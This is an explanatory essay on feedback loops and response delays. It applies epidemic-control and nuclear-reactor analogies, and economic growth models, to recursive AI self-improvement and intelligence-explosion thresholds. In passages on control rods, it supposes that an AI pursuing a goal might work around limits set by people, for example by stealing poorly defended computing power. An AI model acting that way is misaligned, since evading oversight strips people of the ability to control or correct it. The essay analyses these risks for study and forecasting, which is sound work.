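Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of such delays (*Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, 2020). Each simulated outbreak began with 5, 20 or 40 cases, and each case infected a random number of others until it was isolated. The researchers ran every combination of settings 1,000 times and counted an outbreak as controlled if it had no new infections between weeks 12 and 16 and stayed below 5,000 cases.

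The simulations compared two delays between first symptoms and isolation. The short delay averaged 3.8 days, based on the late stage of the SARS outbreak in Singapore, and the long delay averaged 9.1 days, based on the early weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan. The main scenario assumed an R0 of 2.5, 20 initial cases, 15 per cent of transmission before symptoms and 80 per cent of contacts traced. Under those conditions, tracing and isolation controlled 89 per cent of simulated outbreaks with the short delay and 31 per cent with the long one.

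The five-day difference has such a large effect because people in the model took an average of 5.8 days to develop symptoms after infection. Someone infected on the day a patient fell ill would usually still be well when the patient went into isolation 3.8 days later. If isolation took 9.1 days, that person would usually be ill by then and might have infected others.

The strength of the feedback also mattered. With an R0 of 1.5, tracing fewer than half of all contacts was enough in most scenarios. With 2.5 it took more than 70 per cent, and with 3.5 more than 90 per cent. Bringing R0 down to 1 means preventing a share 1 − 1/R0 of infections, which gives the same pattern: 9 per cent at an R0 of 1.1, 33 per cent at 1.5 and 71 per cent at 3.5. Modest measures are therefore enough just above the growth threshold, but isolation has to happen before people pass the disease on. Delay had its largest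 influence at an R0 of 1.5, where a prompt response could succeed and a late one could still fail.

Measures that respond to the total number of cases, such as closing schools, have more time. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time of an outbreak as roughly ln 2 times the generation time, divided by R0 − 1. Combined with the limit of 1.44 doubling times, this means that

τ < generation time/(R0 − 1)

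The correction can lag by ten cycles when R0 is 1.1, by one cycle when R0 is 2, and by half a cycle when R0 is 3. Once the measure is in force, it must still interrupt transmission within each cycle, but the decision to adjust it can come later.

Hellewell and colleagues assumed perfect isolation and set no limit on how many contacts health workers could trace. Many of the outbreaks they controlled peaked at 25 to 100 new cases a week, and 100 cases with 20 contacts each would mean tracing 2,000 people. A health service with less capacity would have the same problem as the Gripen's control surfaces. But their test of control is strict, because an outbreak that is steadily shrinking after 16 weeks still counts as a failure. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026) that "under control" can also mean holding the reproduction number below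 1, or keeping severe cases below what hospitals can manage.

According to the paper's summary, tracing and isolation are sufficient in most scenarios if they are highly effective, but according to its discussion, they are insufficient in most plausible scenarios. Later experience favours the discussion's conclusion. People without symptoms caused a substantial share of COVID-19 infections, and Thompson and colleagues give this as a key reason why the virus still circulates and SARS does not.

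### When the growth rate keeps rising

All these limits assume a steady growth rate. Pesce (2026) points out in *Delayed Neutrons*, an essay that applies Stein's lecture to AI, that growth is gentle only relative to how quickly someone can respond to it. If growth speeds up and response time stays the same, a response that used to be fast enough becomes too slow. Outbreaks can speed up when a pathogen evolves. The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus spread more easily than earlier variants, and Britain needed stricter measures to limit it.

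Suppose a quantity doubles in four months at first, and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. People respond with a lag of three months. The longest lag at which a correction can still work starts at 5.8 months and shrinks with the doubling time. A three-month lag is short enough through the first seven doublings, provided people keep making the correction stronger. The eighth doubling, which begins after 21 months, takes only 1.9 months and lowers the limit to 2.8 months. From then on no correction works, however strong, even though the response has worked every time until then.

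The time available for an emergency stop shrinks in the same way. Suppose people notice a problem when it is three doublings from the damage level and need six months to stop it. If these are the first three doublings, they take almost 11 months, so the stop succeeds with months to spare. If they start with the eighth doubling, they take just over five months, and the stop comes too late.

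## The reactor comparison applied to AI

The limits on response time apply to any quantity whose growth causes further growth, but using them requires a growth rate. Nobody has a reliable rate for recursive self-improvement, so people have argued by comparison with the nuclear pile. Eliezer Yudkowsky made that comparison in November 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog.

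### Yudkowsky's threshold argument

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses Fermi's pile to show that a small change in a repeated step can have a large effect. Adding one more uranium brick, or pulling a control rod out another foot, could take k from 0.9994 to 1.0006, and the reaction would then keep climbing where before it had levelled off. Yudkowsky wrote that Fermi would have endangered students at the University of Chicago if he had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

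That warning overstates the pile's speed. The reaction rate took more than a minute to double, so anyone watching the counters could have pushed a rod back in. If the pile had been left running overnight, there would have been time for over 300 doublings, but heat would have changed or wrecked it long before morning.

Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact, because a self-improving AI has to find a new improvement each time and can't repeatedly apply the same one to the same line of code. He therefore did not expect a smooth curve with a calculable rate. But he thought one could still ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough.

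Yudkowsky expected it to be high because an AI that could rewrite all its own code would have no "protected level", his term for the part of a system that makes improvements but stays nearly fixed itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which he explained this. Natural selection produced cats and people, but they hardly changed how natural selection works. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. If an AI could rewrite all its own code, each gain could also make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky concluded that its growth would be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)", where FOOM is his word for runaway self-improvement.

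Yudkowsky also wrote, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), that no mathematics could predict the course of such growth quantitatively. A reader asked how he could then know that the growth would miss the "keyhole", the exact degree of diminishing returns that would make it gradual. He answered that one can estimate the size of a target without predicting a path towards it.

That is true, but a wider range of conditions than he assumed produces growth that is neither flat nor explosive. Suppose an AI's level x starts at 1 and rises each year at a rate equal to the square root of x. The AI then improves faster as it gets better, but less than proportionately. The solution is x = (1 + t/2)², which reaches 36 after ten years and 121 after twenty, while the growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year to 9 per cent. Any power of x between 0 and 1 gives the same kind of growth, and only steady exponential growth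 requires an exact value, a power of 1.

### Three values of k

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to the pile and treated k as a return on investment. He described three cases.

- **Fizzle, k below 1.** Each further gain takes exponentially more work. An AI that invests w units of work gets back log w, and if it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log w). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, and endless reinvestment raises it only to 6.915.
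- **Combustion, k slightly above 1.** AI speeds up the world economy gradually as it takes over more of the work, and no single AI contributes more than a small part. Yudkowsky thought this would give people some chance to react.
- **Explosion, prompt k well above 1.** An AI improves itself by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers. He called it "prompt critical" because it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

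The last two cases differ in both cycle length and feedback strength. An AI that had to wait for a chip factory at every step would improve slowly even with a high k.

Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy. His evidence for the explosion came mainly from evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also about brains, and AI research could get harder at a different rate.

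### Fermi's safety margin

By 2025 Yudkowsky had shifted his emphasis from the existence of a threshold to people's ignorance of where it lies. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares point out that Fermi's pile had few visible safety measures and stood inside a large city without a containment building. They argue that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the reaction, knew roughly when it would become prompt critical and stopped well short of that point. In their view, inspectors and handbooks would have been little use without that knowledge.

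Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi could have been wrong. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb had three times its expected yield because a form of lithium that its designers had assumed was inert took part in the reaction. If some unknown effect in Fermi's pile had raised k as the number of neutrons grew, his team might not have had time to pour in the cadmium. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a theory of AI even remotely as good as Fermi's theory of the pile.

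The supplement's best example of an unknown threshold is the human brain. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement, notes that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has no extra part for engineering. Gradual changes eventually produced a species that could reach the Moon, and nobody knows which of those changes made the difference. The page suggests that an AI three or four times larger than today's might cross a similar threshold, or that crossing it might take a new design and another decade of research.

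Increasing model size alone has not started runaway growth so far. By the page's own figures, models grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about five successive fourfold increases, although the size of GPT-4 is an unofficial estimate. A later increase might start runaway growth, or the threshold might depend on something else, such as long-term memory.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their main claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on it. They use the threshold to argue against waiting, because very little time may be left once AI is better than people at everything. They also aren't reassured that every such process eventually hits a limit, since the limit may be far too high to protect anyone. These arguments are a good reason to prepare early but weak evidence that a threshold is near, because people who don't know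 where it is can't rule out that it is far away.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that tools can help improve other tools, and that a set of tools can improve very quickly when the cycle is short and the help is strong. But he argued that such bursts usually run out, and that only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the outcome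 depended on how quickly a team's output fed back into its work, and that Engelbart's tools had left the human brains doing that work unchanged.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011, Hanson said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the size of undiscovered insights into the general design of minds. If one insight made a single team's AI better at finding the next than all other teams combined, that team could get far ahead of the others. Hanson thought insights that large were rare. He argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports that he later expressed a similar view, that intelligence consists largely of many tools that are not fully general.

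Hanson accepts that some thresholds exist. He thinks that culture gave our ancestors only minor benefits until there was enough of it, and that this explains why humans advanced so far beyond chimpanzees. But he disputes that one team's AI will cross a comparable threshold alone.

The Fermi comparison could support either Hanson or Yudkowsky. A reader of the 2008 post objected that Hanson was the one with an established theory and a definite prediction, while Yudkowsky was warning him about surprises. Another replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism he could test, whereas Hanson had drawn a rough line through a handful of historical events, but added that Yudkowsky had no numerical model either. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson argued for looking for one in the economic literature on growth.

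Hanson's reply is stronger on who gets ahead than on how fast everyone moves. Progress spread across many AI projects could still outpace human response, just as an epidemic spread across many people can overwhelm a health service. Yudkowsky cites earlier work in which Hanson predicted that the world economy would double every month to every year once machines did most of the work. By Stein's rule of thumb, people would then have to respond within about four days if it doubled monthly, or seven and a half weeks if it doubled yearly. A company might manage that, but a legislature almost certainly would not. Yudkowsky also notes that AIs could share improvements with one another but not with people, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

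### Reactors and bombs

Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison is to a single pile, which does little until it reaches critical mass and then reacts much faster than people assembled it. The comparison is not to the development of nuclear weapons, which is a poor guide to how abruptly AI will develop. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective.

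Grace attributes the jump in explosive power to a change of energy source. Older explosives also used chain reactions, but chemical ones, and there is no natural energy source between chemical bonds and atomic nuclei in strength. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Critical mass explains little of the jump. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosive power would still have risen as much in less than a decade as it would have in about a thousand years at the earlier pace.

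### Pesce's delayed neutrons

Yudkowsky's phrase "prompt critical" implies that AI development still includes some delays. In his 2026 essay, Pesce writes that training a new generation of models takes months, building a chip plant takes three to four years, and building its power supply takes longer. He adds that people have to approve certain changes, such as a looser test or a wider range of permitted actions. He argues that these delays keep AI's improvement slow enough for institutions to respond, as delayed neutrons do for a reactor's operators.

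Pesce is inconsistent about whether these delays will last. He first says that no cleverness inside the loop can shorten the training runs and construction times, but later says that every delay on his list could disappear. Both can be true in a sense. Building a chip plant takes years whatever anyone decides, but an AI that improves through software alone doesn't have to wait for one. Researchers are already building systems that learn while in use, which would avoid the wait for a training run. Companies can also drop human approvals, and Pesce expects competition to push them to.

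A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the average improvement leads to k further ones. A share d of these have to wait for a slow step that takes a time T₂, while the rest take a much shorter time T₁. The growth rate a is then the solution of

k · [(1 − d) · e^(−a·T₁) + d · e^(−a·T₂)] = 1

The table uses a k of 1.2, a slow step of 26 weeks and a fast step of one week. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

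| Share of improvements that must wait, d | Multiplication by fast improvements alone | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 0.36 | 68 weeks |
| 50 per cent | 0.60 | 47 weeks |
| 20 per cent | 0.96 | 16 weeks |
| 10 per cent | 1.08 | 8 weeks |
| None | 1.20 | 4 weeks |

The doubling time falls from more than a year to a month down the table because fewer improvements have to wait, not because any improvement becomes more productive. Between the third and fourth rows, the fast improvements become enough to sustain the growth by themselves, which is the equivalent of prompt critical in a reactor. A company could cross this threshold by removing delays, without any breakthrough.

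In the same model, fast improvements can sustain growth alone once k exceeds 1/(1 − d). That threshold is about 1.0065 for uranium-235, because so few of its neutrons are delayed. If 70 per cent of AI improvements were delayed, the threshold would be about 3.3. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly stress how little separates a working reactor from a prompt critical one, but that margin is narrow because of uranium's properties and need not be narrow in other feedback loops.

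### Matching the parts

| Reactor | Closest counterpart in AI research | What people know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | AI capability | No agreed unit |
| k | Further improvements that the average improvement leads to | No measured value, and it may change as AI improves |
| Delayed fraction, β | Share of improvements that must wait for training, chips, power or approval | No measured value, and companies can change it |
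| Control rods | People who can refuse the next step, or limit its computing power | Companies can remove them, and an AI might work around them |
| Damping | Ideas that get harder to find, or a shortage of computing power | Researchers disagree about its strength |

The most important mismatch involves the first two rows. In AI, the capability that grows also helps determine k, whereas the neutron count in Fermi's pile could rise without changing k. A better AI may be a better researcher, which would raise k, as rising power did at Chernobyl. Or it may use up the easy ideas, which would lower k, as heat does in TRIGA fuel. An AI could therefore cross the threshold without further changes by people, or cross it and then fall back. The unknown effect that Yudkowsky and Soares feared in Fermi's pile would be an ordinary possibility in AI research.

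Control rods are also a weak match for limits on an AI because, as Yudkowsky wrote, uranium bricks do not try to push the rod back out. An AI pursuing a goal might look for a way around a limit, for example by stealing poorly defended computing power. He concluded that economics, which studies agents who work around obstacles, was a better guide than physics.

Pesce counts human approvals both as delayed neutrons and as control rods, but the two have different effects. A reviewer who always approves after a week only lengthens the cycle, while one who sometimes refuses also lowers k. A company that reports a long approval process may therefore have a slower loop but no more control over it.

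Pesce proposes a fixed test as damping, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, which the AI cannot rewrite. The test prevents cheating however fast the AI improves, but it doesn't weaken the feedback. Pesce himself argues that self-improvement judged by such a test "compounds without ceiling", because no false gains hold it back. A shortage of computing power would be closer to the damping in TRIGA fuel, provided the AI could not find a way to need less of it.

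### What would have to be measured

Fermi's pile shows that a small change in feedback can turn a process that levels off into one that keeps growing, and that a somewhat larger change can make it grow too fast for people to respond. The physics does not show that AI research is near either point. To judge that, researchers would need to know k and how it changes as AI improves, what share of improvements is delayed and for how long, and how quickly people respond.

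Fermi could locate the threshold without crossing it because the chains of fissions grew longer as k approached 1. The equivalent test for AI would be to make one extra improvement and count how many others follow from it. If each improvement led to an average of 0.5 more, the total would be two, including the first. At 0.9, the total would be ten, and the loop would be close to sustaining itself. Researchers would have to separate these gains from those that new staff and chips would have brought anyway. They would also have to decide what counts as one improvement, which is hard because, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, no two discoveries are alike.

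The delays are easier to measure than k. Pesce proposes asking how many months pass between one generation of an AI system and the next, and how many people have to sign off on the new version. A company could probably answer both questions from its own records. Estimating k requires a model of how research effort turns into progress, and economists have built several.

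## The growth model of AI research: when progress speeds itself up

Economists avoid counting separate improvements by measuring the overall level of a technology and asking how its growth depends on research effort. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

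A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the scale. In models of AI research, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, an AI needs half as much computing power to reach a given capability.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 52 per cent faster, because some of them pursue the same idea or wait for one another.

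The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. They can help by providing better tools, or hurt by using up the easy ideas. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless research labour increases. With φ at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 41 per cent longer than the one before.

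A growing workforce can make up for this. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, labour has to grow 1.78-fold during each doubling of A to keep the growth rate steady. Along such a steady path, every doubling of labour goes with r doublings of A, where

r = λ/(1 − φ)

In this example r is 1.2. Economists call r the returns to research effort.

### When AI supplies the labour

Better technology may once have increased the number of researchers by letting more people survive. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. This feedback later stopped as richer countries had fewer children. An AI that can do research as well as a person would restore it, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

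If AI does all the research, labour is computing power C times efficiency, L = C · A. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ)

With computing power fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so it rises as A grows if λ + φ is above 1, the acceleration threshold. Since λ + φ > 1 means λ > 1 − φ, this condition is the same as r > 1 when φ is below 1.

In the example above, steady growth required labour to increase 1.78-fold during each doubling of A. AI labour doubles whenever A does, which is more than enough, so growth speeds up. If λ were 0.4, steady growth would require a 2.38-fold increase, but AI labour would still only double, so growth would slow down.

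Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the result for φ = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes four months.

| λ | r | Change in doubling time with each doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7 per cent longer | 56 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7 per cent shorter | 30 months | 2 months |
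| 1 | 2 | 29 per cent shorter | 13 months | 4 days |

Just above the threshold, acceleration starts slowly. With r at 1.2, the pace of progress doubles only after efficiency has doubled ten times, an increase of about a thousandfold. Growth below the threshold can also be very large. With r at 0.8, efficiency still rises about 1,500-fold in the first five years, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

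Suppose a risk grew in proportion to A and people took three months to correct it. Control theory limits that delay to 1.44 doubling times. If r were 1.2, correction could work through the first ten doublings but would fail in the eleventh, two and a half years after the start. If r were 2, it would fail in the third doubling, after about seven months. If r were 0.8, correction would get easier over time.

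Above the threshold, the equation produces singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. With r at 1.2, that date is about five years after the start, and the pace takes half that time to double for the first time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. He treats the date as a sign that something outside the model must take over earlier.

How quickly growth accelerates depends on more than r. With λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.9, r is 2, but each doubling takes only 7 per cent less time than the one before, compared with 29 per cent in the last row of the table. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the sum λ + φ. The two quantities cross 1 together but otherwise differ.

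The threshold is higher if people still do part of the research. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises total research labour by f per cent. Progress then accelerates when f · r > 1, so f must exceed 0.83 if r is 1.2, but only 0.5 if r is 2. If AI can't replace people in the remaining tasks, f may fall as AI labour grows, and those tasks may slow the loop down.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this model describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, because efficiency gains produce more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that was more useful. The bound depends on the assumption that labour rises in proportion to efficiency, which could fail if, for example, a method made an AI cheaper to train but not cheaper to run.

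### Estimates of r

A simple way to estimate r is to assume that a field is on its steady path and divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that this estimate is rough because the field may not be on that path. They also fit the Jones equation with statistical models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps.

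One of their cases is Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured how much less computing power successive versions from 2013 to 2024 needed to play at the same strength. There was a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. The other cases include two branches of AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and two older kinds of problem-solving software.

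| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and the Stockfish figure is a central estimate. The whole range lies above 1 only for SAT solvers, which have little in common with the language models that AI companies are trying to improve. The two AI ranges are compatible with either acceleration or slowdown.

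Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding whose work to count. Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every year. If the number of people on the leading projects doubles every nine months, the simple ratio gives an r of 0.75. If we instead count the wider research field, and it doubles only every two years, r is 2. Erdil and colleagues see a case for both counts, and warn that the difference is large in a new field, where a small group of specialists can grow very quickly.

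The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues met this problem when they estimated r for several technologies. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they couldn't construct a data series for the research behind all of them.

Researchers can also leave out an input. If software improved partly because developers had more computing power for experiments, researchers who base their estimate on staff numbers wrongly attribute those gains to staff. Their estimate would then be too high for a loop in which AI labour grows but computing power does not, and could lead them to conclude wrongly that AI research is already above the threshold.

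The most serious weakness is that the data often can't show that research effort mattered. Setting λ to zero means assuming that adding researchers makes no difference. Erdil and colleagues write that any serious measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than that assumption, and that often none does. Measures could fail this test even if research matters, because effort and efficiency both tend to rise steadily, and two smooth curves contain little information about how one would respond to a sudden change in the other.

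Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put substantial probability on r above 1, the threshold above which AI progress would speed itself up. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they describe the data as weak and the underlying model as misspecified, and they recommend targeted experiments. For example, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of AI labour and the same computing power, then compare their progress.

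In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from the available estimates that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency, among other things, and estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, each doubling would take 87 per cent longer than the last at the bottom of that range and 26 per cent less time at the top.

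*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, gives about a 50 per cent chance that software feedback alone is strong enough for progress to accelerate. That seems a fair reading of such a wide range. Spreading the probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale puts 58 per cent of it above 1, but the problems with the data are reason enough not to insist on the extra 8 points.

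### How much progress fits into a year

Replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers would speed up the work even before feedback had time to act, so r alone does not determine how fast progress would be at the start. Davidson and Houlden included this initial jump in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their simulation repeatedly drew random values for r, the distance to a ceiling on software efficiency, and the initial speed-up, which they assumed was between 2-fold and 32-fold.

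They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from more computing power.

Forethought estimates that effective training compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has recently doubled about every three months. The simplified calculation in the next table assumes that half of this progress came from software, so software efficiency doubled every six months before automation. Using the same λ and φ as before, the table gives the progress made in the first year after automation, measured in years of progress at the recent overall pace.

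| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4-fold | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 8-fold | 2.8 | 4 | ten years' worth in 10.5 months |
| 16-fold | 4.3 | 8 | ten years' worth in 5 months |

Whether r is above or below 1 hardly matters in the first year after a twofold speed-up, but it matters a great deal after an eightfold one, because there is time for many more doublings. If the speed-up is large enough, progress can be rapid even with r below the threshold of 1. With a 16-fold speed-up and an r of 0.8, AI research would slow down all year and still make more than four years of progress.

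People planning a response therefore need to know the initial speed-up at least as urgently as r. The speed-up would also be easier to observe, because it would appear as soon as AI took over the work, while a change in the growth rate takes many doublings to measure.

The ceiling affects the extreme outcomes most. If effective compute doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of about 10¹² in ten years. Forethought estimates that software can improve by about the same factor, so software alone could provide about ten years' worth of progress, after which little room for improvement would remain.

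That estimate has two parts. Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, while a human brain learns with about 10²⁴. Closing that gap would improve efficiency 100,000-fold, equivalent to about four years of progress at the recent pace. The remaining factor of 10⁷ would come from software that learns more efficiently than the brain.

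The second part is little more than informed guesswork. In a discussion of the paper, a co-author said he had interviewed people about possible ways to exceed the brain's efficiency, asked how large the gains might be, and had others review the results. He conceded that the real uncertainty was far wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic outcomes. It should also raise the probability of modest ones, since software might never do much better than the brain.

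The simplified calculation leaves out other limits too. In the eightfold case with r at 1.2, efficiency would be doubling every day and a half when it reached the ceiling. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at a doubling every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. But it also says that training a leading AI system takes about three months, although some improvements to an existing system take much less. In Jones's equation, a gain in efficiency becomes extra labour immediately, so the equation doesn't show how much this delay would change the result.

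The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described a much faster course in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In this scenario, an AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by December. In the accompanying forecast, the speed-up in algorithmic progress rises from about 5-fold at the first stage to about 2,000-fold at the second. The second figure is far above Forethought's theoretical maximum, though the two are measured slightly differently.

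The new model the group published in December 2025 treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Once AI has automated coding, further acceleration depends largely on whether its research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Jones's equation involves the same comparison, but with the number of researchers in place of their quality. In the new model, fully automated coding would therefore not be enough by itself to start an explosion.

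### Software, chips and the economy

AI can increase the supply of AI labour by improving software, by helping to design better chips, and by earning money that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) combine software, hardware and the wider economy in one model, where research in one sector can speed up research in another. Halperin and Houlden earlier did the mathematical work behind Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which explains the conditions for acceleration in words.

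A simple version of such a model shows why the combination matters. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and let H be the computing power of one chip and N the number of chips. AI labour is then

L = A · H · N

Suppose that a doubling of L eventually produces r_A doublings of software efficiency and r_H doublings of chip performance, and that it raises output enough to pay for e doublings of the number of chips. Labour then doubles r_A + r_H + e times in return for the original doubling, and the combined loop accelerates if

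r_A + r_H + e > 1

Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. For example, if r_A is 0.5, r_H is 0.4 and e is 0.2, each is below 1 but they total 1.1. So if r for software is estimated to be below 1, progress could still accelerate, but only with contributions from the other two loops.

The evidence for chips looks stronger than the evidence for software. According to Forethought, each doubling of hardware research effort has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought expects a lower figure in future, because part of the past effort went into things other than thinking and because chips are getting closer to physical limits, but it thinks the figure will probably stay above one.

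Chip production needs no new ideas to come close to the threshold. If robots can build everything that chip production requires, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. That puts the loop exactly at 1, as long as raw materials don't run short, and any improvement in the robots pushes it above. Forethought gives these rough estimates:

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Main delay |
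|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | Training a new AI, about three months |
| Chip technology | 65 per cent | 75 per cent | Refitting factories and printing new chips, many months |
| Chip production | 80 per cent | 90 per cent | Building new factories, years |

These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The combined estimates look conservative. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate alone would be 82.5 per cent, even without counting cases in which two weak loops succeed together. A figure of 75 per cent makes sense if the same mistake could affect both estimates, for instance if AI labour proved less useful for research than expected.

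The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Adding them can take the system past the threshold without bringing the doubling time close to the length of a software cycle. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, the software and chip design loops are too weak to accelerate progress, and growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because new factories take a long time to build. The doubling time eventually falls to months or less. In another scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the hardware loops drive growth later.

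The slower loops also have more room to grow. Forethought estimates that better chips could multiply effective compute by a further 10⁶, and building more of them could multiply it by another 10⁵ before the energy available on Earth became a limit. Together with software, these gains would equal about 19 years of progress at the recent pace, compared with ten for software alone.

The source of the acceleration matters as much as its strength for people trying to respond. A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres, and outsiders might not notice until the company released or announced something. Forethought expects that it would most likely begin in the United States and would concentrate power among those who own the algorithms and chips. An explosion that depended on chips would involve suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands,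 and one that needed new factories would be visible for years before the factories produced any chips.

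## Is AI research above the threshold now? The 2026 calibration

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put current numbers into a growth model of AI research and estimated that the feedback is a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. In a METR note, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. Both findings could be right, because progress can speed up a great deal while the feedback stays below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

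### Three terms

The model follows a loop. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI works out for each model from many benchmarks. Let b stand for the strength of the whole loop:

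b = r · s · m

Here r is again the returns to research effort, in doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort; s is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one ECI point; and m is the number of ECI points AI gains when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.72. Progress sustains its own acceleration when b is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r as the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth. Effort combines researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, with the growth of each input weighted by its share of spending. These weights assume that a company spends its money well, so that it puts 30 per cent of its budget into an input if 1 per cent more of that input would raise research effort by 0.3 per cent. Each year, efficiency has roughly tripled, staff numbers have grown two- to threefold and the supply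 of AI chips has grown a little over threefold. Efficiency and effort have therefore grown at about the same rate, so r is about 1.

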